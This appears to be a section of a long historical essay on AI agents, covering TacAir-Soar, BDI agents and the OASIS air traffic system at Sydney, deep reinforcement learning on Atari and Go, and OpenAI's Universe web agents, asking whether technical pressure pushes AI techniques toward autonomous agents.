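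On the first two days, the TacAir-Soar aircraft shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainee pilots did, because they had to fight off those the trainees had failed to stop. This kept them from their main jobs of bombing airfields and attacking air defences. By the end of the week, the trainees had improved enough that the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets.

The military wanted computer-generated pilots that people could not tell from human ones. One trainee, separated from his flight leader, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it until an exercise controller stepped in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the trainee was not trying to tell them apart. The developers also linked the program's rules to the military documents and expert interviews they were based on, so reviewers could check where a behaviour came from. After the exercises,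 the reviewers asked for more explanation, and the developers built a display showing how each simulated pilot interpreted the situation and what it decided as a result.

At the Coyote '98 demonstration, TacAir-Soar served as wingman to a human pilot, who gave orders by voice. One pilot used imprecise wording, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot told it to turn to a new heading, it asked for an authentication code and stayed on course, because its procedures required it to verify orders from anyone it could not identify. TacAir-Soar had wide authority to act, and could fire simulated missiles at simulated targets without anyone approving the shot, but that authority depended on rules about who could command it.

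Nielsen worked for Soar Technology, a company founded to bring TacAir-Soar into military use, so he had an interest in its success. But the paper reports several faults, which makes the favourable results somewhat easier to believe.

### How much of this was pressure?

TacAir-Soar supports the idea of convergence pressure better than Shakey does. A working problem solver existed first, and a customer then wanted one that could act because it was short of people. But that customer, DARPA, had helped pay for Soar when it was still solving puzzles, as had the Office of Naval Research, which later helped fund Robo-Soar. Feldmann and Muller, in *DARPA STOW Synthetic Forces*, credit both Laird and Rosenbloom with significant contributions as members of DARPA's Synthetic Forces team. The researchers who supplied the agents were therefore close to the people asking for them.

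Soar also built on earlier work. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom trace its direct ancestry to a 1956 theorem-proving program and then to the General Problem Solver, whose means-ends analysis Shakey's planner had also used. Shakey and Soar are not fully independent cases, since they shared a technical ancestor and a major funder.

### ACT-R and the study of human minds

Soar and ACT-R, which was developed by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues, are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Laird says ACT-R emphasizes cognitive modelling and connections to the structure of the brain. Cognitive modelling means writing a program that performs a task the way people do, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. For example, the time people take to decide whether an item was on a list they memorized increases linearly with the length of the list, and a good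 model should show the same increase.

A model of this kind may have a control loop in which it reads a simulated screen and presses a simulated key. Researchers use it to generate predictions, which they compare with data from human volunteers. Its actions matter only inside the experiment, so in practice it is a scientific tool, even if the program contains a small agent.

Soar and ACT-R overlap. Soar's designers also offered it as a theory of human cognition, and Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, presented TacAir-Soar to cognitive scientists. Soar later adopted ACT-R's method of ranking memories for retrieval by how recently and often the agent has used them. But a university lecture note, *TacAir Soar*, contrasts Soar, which has been used mostly in AI simulations, with ACT, which is for modelling particular data.

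Soar and ACT-R had much in common, but their main uses differed because their users wanted different things. ACT-R is a counterexample to the claim that such a technique has to end up in a deployed agent. It is weaker evidence about the effects of commercial or military pressure, since a psychologist studying memory gains little by using the model for practical tasks.

### Soar's later agents

Soar is now free, open-source software, and its developers still use it mainly for agents. Laird, Kinkade and colleagues describe agents for training simulations and computer games, as well as links to robot simulators and a simple mobile robot. By 2022, researchers had used Soar on more than 20 real robots, and some agents had run for 30 days without interruption.

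The architecture has also gained separate memories for facts and past experiences, a system for reasoning about images and space, and reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes. Soar uses the learned values only when its other preferences do not settle a choice. A designer can therefore write rules against collisions from the start and let the robot learn the finer details of steering by trial and error.

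Laird rates Soar on 15 abilities that a general human-like agent should have, giving it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five and "no" on two. It lacks a sense of self and a store of common sense. Laird concedes that a harsher judge would change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial", because demonstrating an ability once does not show that an agent has it across the range of tasks a general agent would face. Soar gets a "partial" for language. Rosie, a Soar agent that learns games and household tasks from a human instructor, can follow instructions in restricted English but cannot handle unrestricted language.

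## Belief-desire-intention agents and air traffic control at Sydney

An agent that plans in a changing world has to decide how often to reconsider its plans. The designers of Shakey and Soar both faced this question, and it was the central design problem for researchers working on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent keeps separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and the record of intentions exists largely to stop the agent from reconsidering every decision.

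SRI, the institute that built Shakey, also developed one of the first belief-desire-intention systems in the 1980s. It backed the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, which opened in Melbourne in 1988, and Michael Georgeff moved from SRI to direct it. The new institute's projects included OASIS, a program that worked out the order in which aircraft should land at Sydney airport.

### Why an agent needs intentions

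A program can fail by reconsidering its choices too often or too rarely. As Rao and Georgeff explain in *BDI Agents* (1995), classical decision theory requires a program to choose again whenever its circumstances change, but they may change again before it has an answer. Conventional software, once started, runs to the end without checking whether its task is still possible or worth doing.

The philosopher Michael Bratman had already described a middle course in a 1987 book on human reasoning. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment, which is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. People who have decided on a course of action tend not to fully consider options that conflict with it. Someone who plans to catch the nine o'clock train doesn't compare it with every passing bus, but does think again on hearing that the line has closed. Martha Pollack worked with Bratman on a computer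 version of the theory. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a collection of panel statements by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, she writes that Bratman had wondered why people form intentions at all and concluded that intentions keep their reasoning focused.

Rao and Georgeff reached a similar position from the engineering side. They listed six features of tasks like air traffic management:

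- The environment can develop in many ways. The wind, for example, changes unpredictably.
- The system can do many things, such as asking an aircraft to change speed, take a longer path or circle in a holding pattern.
- It has many objectives, and may not be able to achieve them all at once.
- The best action depends on conditions outside the computer.
- No single observation reveals all of those conditions. Wind reports come from some aircraft, at some times and places.
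- The environment changes at roughly the pace at which the system can calculate and act.

The right action depends on outside conditions that the system can only partly observe, so it has to store information about them, called its beliefs, and keep that information up to date. The system also needs a record of its objectives and their priorities, which are its desires. With beliefs and desires alone, it could choose an action using decision theory. But conditions may change while it is choosing or acting, and starting again each time would be impractical. It therefore also has to keep a record of what it chose, and this record is its intentions.

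The argument also assumes, as Rao and Georgeff state, that the system can tell at once when a change might be significant. If noticing an important change took as much work as making a new plan, intentions would save no work.

Rao and Georgeff also connected the three records mathematically to decision theory. A decision tree has branches for the system's choices and for chance events. They split the tree at every chance event into smaller trees, one for each way the environment might turn out. The probabilities of these trees represent beliefs, the payoffs on their paths represent desires, and the paths the system selects represent intentions. For an arriving aircraft, each possible wind speed gives a separate tree, whose branches are the speeds and altitudes the aircraft could fly. The desired paths reach the runway at the right time, and the intended paths are the best of these for fuel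 use and similar criteria. Where nobody has good estimates of the probabilities and payoffs, the theory uses a plain yes or no instead.

People can use these psychological terms without taking a view about machine minds. Georgeff points out that a belief may be the value of a variable, a goal a record in memory, and an intention a running process that the system can interrupt.

### Bold and cautious agents

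Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how much it helps an agent to commit to its plans. They simulated a robot that moved around a grid collecting points. The points appeared, disappeared and changed value while the robot planned and moved, so no plan stayed good for long. A cautious robot replanned at every change, while a bold one replanned only at crucial moments. Kinny and Georgeff compared how efficiently the robots collected points when the grid changed at different speeds.

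Georgeff later cited the results as evidence against both extremes. A robot that never replanned did better than the cautious one when the grid changed slowly, but quickly became worse as the changes sped up. He concluded that an agent should commit to its plans but be able to reconsider them at the right moments.

*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes how Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in a richer version of the same simulated world. Her agent carried tiles to holes, built stockpiles and had to keep itself supplied with fuel. She tested 14 degrees of commitment, ranging from an agent that seldom reconsidered its options before finishing a plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it noticed. She ran each version 51 times at each of 11 rates of change. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick was the time the agent took to move one unit.

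The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, but its advantage varied. The t statistic, which compares the difference in scores with the variation between runs, was 1.1 in the slowest world, too low to rule out chance. It rose to 7.0 at a rate of 20 and fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60. In slow worlds the agent usually had enough time to think, so thinking less gained it little. As the pace increased, deliberating did more harm, but so did ignoring a good opportunity. In the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything.

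Pollack had helped develop both the theory and the simulation, and she describes the differences as "not enormous". Her results support commitment for agents that think slowly compared with the events around them. They don't show where air traffic control falls on that scale, and a faster computer would presumably reduce the time lost to caution.

### The interpreter loop

Rao and Georgeff's design has a queue of events and three data structures, one each for beliefs, desires and intentions. The program sets up its initial state and then repeats seven steps. Suppose an agent is responsible for getting one aircraft to the runway on time, and the aircraft has just passed a radio beacon a minute late.

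1. **Generate options.** The agent reads the event queue and lists possible responses, such as a higher speed or a later landing time.
2. **Deliberate.** It selects one or more of the options, in this case the higher speed.
3. **Update intentions.** It adds the selected option to its intentions.
4. **Execute.** If an intention calls for a basic action now, the agent performs it. Here it sends a message recommending the new speed.
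5. **Get new external events.** It adds anything that has happened outside during the cycle to the queue.
6. **Drop successful attitudes.** It deletes the desires it has achieved and the intentions it has completed.
7. **Drop impossible attitudes.** It deletes the desires and intentions that it can no longer fulfil.

Designers can choose what makes an agent give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, which the table illustrates with an agent that intends its aircraft to land at 01:03.

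| Strategy | How the agent treats new information | What happens to the 01:03 landing |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the commitment | The agent keeps aiming for 01:03 even when radar data show that the aircraft cannot make it |
| Single-minded | It accepts changes to its beliefs and drops the commitment if they require it | The agent gives up 01:03 once it believes that the time is out of reach |
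| Open-minded | It accepts changes to both beliefs and desires | The agent also gives up 01:03 if another aircraft's landing has become more important |

Rao and Georgeff did not recommend one strategy for every purpose, and left the choice to whoever builds the application.

### Making the loop fast enough

No computer could run the ideal agent that the loop describes, because it would believe every logical consequence of its beliefs, and no procedure can compute them all. Even a more limited theorem prover might take unpredictably long, which is dangerous when an aircraft is approaching. SRI's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor dMARS, which the Melbourne institute developed, therefore used a simpler version of the loop.

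They stored beliefs only as plain facts about the current state of the world, such as an aircraft's latitude and longitude, and excluded statements containing "or" or "if". They also used plans written in advance by people. Each plan has a trigger, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body that lists actions or subgoals. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) shows a plan for checking an aircraft's progress. The aircraft's arrival at a checkpoint triggers the plan, which subtracts the expected arrival time from the actual one. If the difference is within a set limit, the plan ends. Otherwise the agent has to construct a new flight plan.

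The third simplification was that PRS kept each intention as a stack, with a general plan at the bottom and the more detailed plans for carrying it out above. Most programming languages keep track of unfinished subroutines in the same way. An agent could have several stacks at once, running some and suspending others until a condition held. Designers could also make an agent more or less committed to its intentions by controlling which changes to them it noticed on the next cycle.

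PRS mostly looked up a suitable plan instead of building one, as Shakey's planner had done. This was much faster but left the agent dependent on what its programmers had foreseen, though they could add plans for new situations without rewriting the old ones. Rao and Georgeff report that in an air-combat simulation, replacing rules written in FORTRAN with plans cut the time to change a simulated pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day. They were promoting their own software, but favourable reporting alone is unlikely to explain such a large reduction.

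The result resembled Soar. Milind Tambe, a Soar researcher on the same panel as Georgeff and Pollack, matched Soar's selected operators to intentions, its current state to beliefs, its goals to desires, and its conditions for ending an operator to a commitment strategy. Tambe also complained that neither research community knew enough about the other's work, which suggests that they did not simply copy the design from each other. But both groups wanted to build agents, and both built simulated combat pilots, so similar designs are not very surprising.

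### OASIS at Sydney airport

At major Australian airports in the early 1990s, a controller called the Flow Director set the landing order of arriving aircraft. The Flow Director usually settled an aircraft's landing time by about 20 minutes before touchdown, and asked pilots to change speed, alter their path or circle to meet it. Other controllers kept aircraft safely apart. In good weather Sydney could land 60 aircraft an hour on two intersecting runways, but only 12 with some other runway combinations.

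The Civil Aviation Authority helped fund OASIS to support the Flow Director. The system had one software agent for each arriving aircraft and a few global agents for shared tasks. Rao and Georgeff reported that up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once. Each aircraft agent predicted when its aircraft would arrive, compared the prediction with radar data, and worked out how to meet the assigned landing time. The global agents included a sequencer, a wind model, a checker for violations of the separation rules, a coordinator, and an interface to the Flow Director.

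If one aircraft is late, its pilot may be flying too slowly or the wind may differ from the forecast, and it is hard to tell which from that aircraft's data alone. The aircraft agents therefore sent their observations to the wind model, which compared several aircraft in the same area and improved the predictions for all of them.

The sequencer chose the landing order using a search based on A\*, the route-finding method from the Shakey project. It could stop at any time and return the best order found so far, which was sometimes good enough when there was no time to find the best possible one. Ljungberg and Lucas give an example with three Boeing 737s, two from the south and one from the north, that have to land at least three minutes apart.

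| Aircraft | Landing time if left alone | Assigned time | Options for the Flow Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| First from the south | 01:01 | 01:00 | Speed up from 300 to 320 knots |
| From the north | 01:02 | 01:03 | Slow down to 280 knots, or fly 7.5 nautical miles further |
| Second from the south | 01:03 | 01:06 | Slow down to 260 knots, or fly 23 nautical miles further |

This order causes four minutes of delay in total. If the first aircraft landed at its natural time of 01:01, the other two would each have to land a minute later, raising the total to six. The agent for the northern aircraft rejected circling in a holding pattern, which normally takes at least four minutes, because the aircraft needed to lose only one.

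Suppose the Flow Director chooses the speed changes, and the northern aircraft then passes a radio beacon a minute late. Its agent recommends going back to 300 knots, which recovers the minute and keeps the landing at 01:03. If the aircraft had been too late to catch up, its agent would have asked the sequencer for a new landing time, and the aircraft behind it would have had to land later too.

The sequencer followed the single-minded strategy. It kept a schedule until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed in the planned order or that the next one could not meet its assigned time. If the wind shifted but every aircraft could still land on time, it left the schedule alone. Under classical decision theory, it should have recalculated the whole sequence, since the new wind might have made another order slightly better. OASIS sometimes missed a small improvement this way, but it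 saved computation and probably also spared controllers and pilots repeated changes to their instructions.

An agent in OASIS offered options, the Flow Director picked one or gave a different instruction, and a pilot flew the aircraft. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, a description of the system from the mid-1990s, presents this arrangement as a way to avoid the inflexibility of full automation. When Rao and Georgeff write that the aircraft agents were "responsible for flying the aircraft", they are describing the agents' role in the model. OASIS was designed as an agent, with a control loop that kept working towards each landing time until the aircraft was down, but it was used as a tool and had no authority over anything outside the computer.

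The same software had much more authority in the air-combat simulations, where its agents chose tactics for simulated pilots. The difference must have come from the setting. A mistake at Sydney could have endangered passengers, while a mistake in the simulations could only lose a simulated aircraft.

### After the Sydney trials

By August 1992, after two and a half years of development, OASIS could handle a realistic simulation of a peak period with 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. It then ran alongside normal operations at Sydney, using live radar data, and successfully completed its operational tests in April 1995. The Melbourne institute began work on HORIZON, a commercial version for any airport, and expected to release it in late 1997. It is unclear whether any airport bought HORIZON. The institute closed in 1999.

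Sydney later used a different program, Maestro. Airservices Australia's *Air Traffic Flow Management* (2016), a briefing for pilots, names it as the sequencing tool for arrivals at Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane. Maestro works out a landing order from each aircraft's position and speed and displays it to controllers, who decide how to achieve it. According to FlightGlobal, Airservices had earlier extended the program's range at Sydney from 100 to 1,000 nautical miles, so that aircraft could adjust their arrival times hours ahead instead of circling near the airport.

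Maestro probably descends from a French system of the same name, which was already in use at Orly airport near Paris when Ljungberg and Lucas wrote their paper. They describe the French system as conventional software written in the programming language Ada. It tracked each aircraft's progress against the plan but could handle only one runway. Frankfurt had used another conventional program, COMPAS, since 1989. It also could handle only one runway, and it did not monitor aircraft after setting the sequence.

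It is unclear why Sydney did not adopt OASIS permanently. Price, maintenance or the institute's closure may have mattered more than the quality of the software. Still, the outcome is evidence against a strong pressure towards agents, because the airport had tested a system with a full agent design, and two decades later its controllers were using a program that displayed a landing order and doing the rest of the work themselves.

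### A specialist technology

Supporters of BDI hoped to use it well beyond air traffic control. Georgeff argued that businesses increasingly needed software that could handle uncertain, changing conditions, and that only software agents could meet this need. Engineers used PRS and dMARS to diagnose faults on the space shuttle and to manage telephone networks and business processes. From 1996 a new industry body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, developed standards for communication between agents. Andrew Lucas, who co-wrote the 1992 OASIS paper, founded Agent Oriented Software in Melbourne in 1997, and the company released JACK, a commercial BDI platform, the same year. But as Levick (2023) recounts in *AOS drives AI innovation*, the company found its niche in air-combat modelling for Australia's defence research organization, and it also worked with the UK Ministry of Defence.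 This market is much smaller than the one for business software.

One likely reason is that programmers could get many of the benefits without a BDI platform. If a belief can be a database entry and an intention an interruptible process, a skilled team can write both in an ordinary programming language. The air traffic systems written in FORTRAN, C and Ada were less flexible than OASIS, but airports used them every day. Standards for messages between agents did not change this, because they helped only people who had already decided to use agents.

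Agent systems were also hard to design well. In *Modelling and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, Kinny and Georgeff warned that without better design methods, large agent systems would be unreliable and difficult to maintain. They adapted methods from object-oriented programming because many developers already knew it. In object-oriented programming, software is built from units that combine data with the operations on that data. This familiarity made agents easier to learn, but may also have made them look like an unnecessary addition to object-oriented programming.

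The basic BDI model also had a technical limitation: it had no method for learning, so people had to write and update the plan library by hand. Pollack replied, correctly, that nothing in Bratman's theory prevents an agent from learning, but a company choosing software in the late 1990s would have had to add the learning itself. It is hard to judge which of these reasons mattered most. Consumer software agents, a separate line of products from the same decade, also failed to make agents a standard way of building software.

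### BDI agents and language models

BDI researchers have since used machine learning to reduce the handwritten part of their agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 papers that combine the two, 50 of which use language models. In a common design, the language model turns observations into beliefs written as ordinary text and then plans actions from them. Other designs keep more of the older structure. In one from 2021, a learned decision tree suggests actions to a BDI agent, which chooses between following the suggestion and following its expert-written knowledge.

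The numbers overstate the revival of BDI itself, because Agiollo and Omicini included systems whose developers never called them BDI agents, as long as their parts could be matched to beliefs, desires or intentions. They also worry that developers of newer agents increasingly ignore these concepts. Their review mainly classifies designs, so it is stronger evidence that people can combine BDI with language models than that the combination outperforms a language model in a simpler program.

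Researchers have also neglected belief revision. Of the 98 papers, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning or both, but only seven deal with revising beliefs when new information contradicts old. Most of those seven describe how to convert sensor data into beliefs but do not fully work out how to resolve a conflict. Belief revision affects commitment because a single-minded agent gives up an intention only when its beliefs change. Neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, and an agent that accepts those outputs as fact may abandon a good plan or keep to one that has failed.

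## Deep reinforcement learning: neural networks trained to act

People had to write the plans for BDI agents by hand. Reinforcement learning reduces that work by letting a program try actions and rewarding the ones that turn out well. In the 2010s researchers combined it with deep neural networks, whose best-known successes until then were in recognizing images and speech.

### An image classifier with a joystick

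In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that sorted photographs into categories with far fewer errors than earlier programs. It was a convolutional network, which passes small filters over every part of an image. The first layers pick out simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. During training, a program compares the network's answers with labels that people supplied and adjusts the filters to reduce errors. The finished network was a tool that took in a picture and returned a label.

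A year later DeepMind, a London company that Google soon bought, trained a convolutional network to play Atari games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) reused the code that had run AlexNet's filters on graphics chips. The code accepted only square images, so they cropped the Atari screen to 84 by 84 pixels.

The deep Q-network (DQN) had one output for each action the game allowed, between 4 and 18, whereas AlexNet had one for each category of picture. Each DQN output estimated how much reward the agent could still expect if it took that action now. The program gave the network the last four frames, which showed how things were moving, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. At first it chose actions entirely at random to explore, and after a million frames it still did so one time in ten.

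About 20 years earlier, a neural network called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and become better than the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case. Others showed that Q-learning, the method DeepMind later used, could become unstable when combined with a neural network. Most of the field therefore turned to simpler formulas, which needed hand-designed descriptions of the screen.

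Reinforcement learning researchers already had agents in 2013 and wanted a better way to process images. As with Shakey, the researchers wanted an agent first, so this is weak evidence of convergence pressure.

### Learning from a score

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

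Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a slightly better-informed estimate because it includes one step of real experience.

In Pong, a network might assign "down" a value of 0 when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The agent presses down, misses the ball and receives a reward of −1. A new rally begins, in which the network's highest action value is 0.1. DeepMind set γ to 0.99, so the target is −1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.901. If α is 0.1, the value of "down" falls from 0 to about −0.09. Repeating the update would bring it close to −0.9, which happens to be the value DeepMind's trained network assigned to "down" in a similar position.

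The step before the miss earned no reward, so its target is 0.99 times the best estimated value in the next situation. The effect of winning or losing a point therefore spreads backwards through the estimates, one step at a time. If the agent never wins or loses a point, it has no rewards to learn from.

DQN adjusted the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between target and estimate. Because it didn't store a separate value for every screen, each adjustment also changed the values of similar screens. This allowed it to handle screens it had never seen, but it also caused the instability that had discouraged researchers. DeepMind addressed the instability in two ways.

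With experience replay, the program stored up to a million recent frames of experience and trained on small random samples of them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and an agent that currently prefers moving left mostly collects experience of the left side of the screen. Random samples mix old and new situations, and replay lets the program learn from the same experience many times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

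In the 2015 version, DeepMind added a target network, an older copy of the main network that is used to calculate the targets. An update that raises the estimated value of one screen tends to raise the estimate for the next screen too. If the main network calculates its own targets, this raises the target, which leads to another increase, and the estimates can keep growing. Because the copy changes only at intervals, the targets stay fixed between changes while the main network learns to match them.

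### Forty-nine games

The 2013 version played seven games and beat an expert human player on three of them. Two years later, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, used the same design and settings across 49 games. DQN outscored the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100, it scored above 75 on 29 games, which the team counted as roughly human level. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and destroyed them from above.

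DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games. Each network learned from about 38 days' worth of play, while the human tester practised for about two hours.

DQN did worst on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to do a lot correctly before scoring any points. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) attributed this to random exploration, which hardly ever reached a reward. They started training from positions saved during human play and got substantially better results on both games. DQN also discounted future rewards, which can't have helped on games that need long plans. It chose an action about 15 times a second, so a reward seven seconds away counted for about a third of its value, and one a minute away for about one eight-thousandth. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook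 on reinforcement learning and games, success across 57 Atari games came in 2020, with a system that used an extra controller to manage the learning.

The Atari player was an agent, with a control loop and full authority over its joystick, though it pursued each goal for only minutes. It had little practical use. Kumaran and Hassabis hoped the technology would lead to products, and imagined someone asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

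### AlphaGo

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. One of its neural networks estimated who would win from a given position. On its own, this network would have been only a tool, but AlphaGo used its estimates in a search through possible moves and replies, so it could look ahead and correct a mistaken initial estimate. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves. The search chose better moves than the network alone, the network trained on those moves and the results of the games, and the improved network made the search stronger.

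Developers who wanted only a good evaluator therefore had a technical reason to build a player, at least for training. But few other tasks are like board games, which a program can easily play millions of times and whose rules always determine the winner.

### A screen, a keyboard and a mouse

OpenAI, a research laboratory founded in late 2015, wanted agents that could do more than play one game. It pointed out that AlphaGo could not play a different board game even if someone explained the rules to it.

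OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform for training agents on ordinary computer programs. An agent received screen pixels through remote desktop software and sent back key presses and mouse movements, while a second connection delivered its rewards. Because agents used the same interface as people, OpenAI didn't need access to a program's code. In principle, an agent could edit a spreadsheet or design a building as well as play games. The first release had a thousand environments, mostly simple web games written in Flash.

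Rewards were harder to provide than screen images. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward function at launch. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a convolutional network to read the score off the screen, and the agents' training depended on this tool.

The programs in OpenAI's *Universe* also ran in real time. An Atari emulator can be paused while the agent chooses an action, but OpenAI warned in its instructions for *Universe* that agents could take no "thinking breaks". Over the public internet, an agent needed about 150 milliseconds to see something, choose an action and have it take effect.

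In one of the first results, an agent trained for an hour won at Pong by 17 points in a game played to 21. The game ran at four times the normal speed, so people playing the same version lost by at least 11 points. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games, but agents could learn some of the browser tasks only by imitating recordings of people.

OpenAI hoped that Universe would do for agents what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had done for computer vision. The error rate on ImageNet had dropped from 28 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2016. In *Issue 19* of a newsletter sent out on launch day, Jack Clark (2016) expected environments and computing power to replace fixed datasets as AI's strategic battleground. Clark worked at OpenAI and had helped build Universe, but his view was common at the time. Two years later, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018)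 wrote that the number of papers using the standard Atari testbed had "exploded".

The browser tasks became a separate benchmark. For *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) paid online workers to write questions that a person could answer using a real website, and to record themselves answering them. The team stored the web traffic so that the site would behave the same way each time. A simpler set, Mini World of Bits or MiniWoB, had 80 tasks in a window of 160 by 210 pixels, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program.

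Agents completed some of these tasks, but the paper, as quoted by The Decoder, concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large". The team had collected only 17 hours of human demonstrations. Agents that only imitated these demonstrations solved 5 percent more tasks than an agent acting at random, according to a later DeepMind paper. OpenAI eventually retired Universe and directed its users to Retro, a library of older video games.

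### Why random clicking failed

An agent that starts by playing Pong at random can learn the game because it sometimes scores by accident. In the 2013 tests, a random player lost by 20.4 points on average, so it won about one point every two games. Those few points were enough for Q-learning to start working backwards to the moves that led to them.

Agents rarely earn a reward by accident on web tasks. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes tasks that give a single reward at the end, +1 for complete success and −1 for anything else. To forward an email, an agent has to click the right message, click "Forward", type the right address and click "Send". If only one of 20 possible actions is right at each step, random choices will succeed about once in 160,000 (20⁴) attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, one computer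 would need about 18 days of continuous running to succeed once. A laboratory with many computers could manage this, but a 13-step task would take about 80 quadrillion attempts.

Until the first success, every attempt earns −1, so the agent can't tell that an attempt with three correct steps came closer than one with none. Web pages also have a large set of possible actions that changes from page to page, whereas an Atari joystick always offers the same few. *DOM-Q-NET*, by Jia, Kiros and Ba, addresses this second problem.

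The usual remedy was to train the agent first to imitate recordings of people, but a few recordings show only a few of the pages an agent may meet. Liu and colleagues used the recordings to narrow the agent's search. From a demonstration of forwarding an email, their program derived workflows such as "click an email title, click a 'Forward' button, type an email address into a box, click a 'Send' button". The agent then explored only actions that fitted one of these workflows. If this left four options at each step in the example above, success would take about 256 attempts instead of 160,000.

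The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the same neural network when trained either with ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning or with workflow-guided exploration.

| Task | Steps needed | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Workflow-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick up to 6 named checkboxes | 7 | 98 | 100 |
| Tick 5 to 12 named checkboxes | 13 | 0 | 84 |
| Carry out a task in an email inbox | 4 | 43 | 99 |
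| The same, with the instruction in everyday language | 4 | 28 | 93 |
| Act on every matching post in a social media feed | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The agents that started by imitating people often pressed "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the checkboxes varied. Others ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly. Workflows fixed much of this with at most ten demonstrations per task. But these agents had an easier interface than Universe's, since they chose page elements directly instead of aiming a mouse. The researchers also left out half of the original 80 tasks because they required other kinds of action or specialized reasoning such as algebra.

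Reinforcement learning sometimes worked without demonstrations. *Learning to navigate the web* describes a DQN agent that practised on automatically generated instructions and then completed several difficult tasks every time. People still had to design the practice tasks, which is hard to do for the whole web.

DeepMind returned to the original idea with far more data. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) had 77 people record 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks, about 6,300 hours of data. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard, and its average score matched that of people. Training with imitation or reinforcement learning alone gave much worse results than combining them. They concluded that the main thing missing in 2017 was enough human data. However, the tasks were small and took place in a toy browser window, and the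 agent chose the text it typed from a list supplied with each task.

### Text prediction takes over

By 2022 researchers had found a much larger record of what people know and do in billions of pages of text written for other reasons. A language model learns from such text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released two of these models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both were tools rather than agents, and they soon drew more attention than any game-playing agent.

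Breadth was a large part of language models' appeal. A DQN network could play one game, while a language model could translate, summarize and write simple programs without separate training for each. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that reinforcement learning had mastered closed problems with precise rewards but had not made the leap from simulation to reality. In their view, human data covered a huge variety of tasks, but agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they date this "era of human data" from GPT-3. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so they are not neutral about what was lost. But people who prefer language models agree with their account of why the field moved.

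One of these, the researcher Shunyu Yao, writes in *The Second Half* that OpenAI's plan to turn the computer into a game never came close to solving web navigation because its agents lacked priors, meaning what a system has learned before it starts a task. Someone who has read a lot of English would expect to find "Forward" after opening an email, even in an unfamiliar program. If a language model gave an agent an even chance of choosing correctly at each step, the four-step task would take about 16 attempts and the 13-step task about 8,000. Reinforcement learning would then have some successes to learn from, and developers later used it to train language models for such tasks.

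Andrej Karpathy, who worked on both Universe and World of Bits, has come to a similar view. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the years of training agents on games a "misstep" and the web project "way too early". The rewards were too sparse, and he thinks the language model had to come first.

### Defeat or delay?

This episode complicates the claim that every technique ends up inside an agent. In 2016 some of the best-funded laboratories in AI wanted agents, knew how to build the loop, and had a general interface to almost any program, but they still couldn't produce an agent that was useful on an ordinary computer. The neural networks that people used in the meantime mostly recognized speech, translated text or labelled pictures, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. If convergence pressure had determined which technique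 led the field, text prediction should not have overtaken reinforcement learning.

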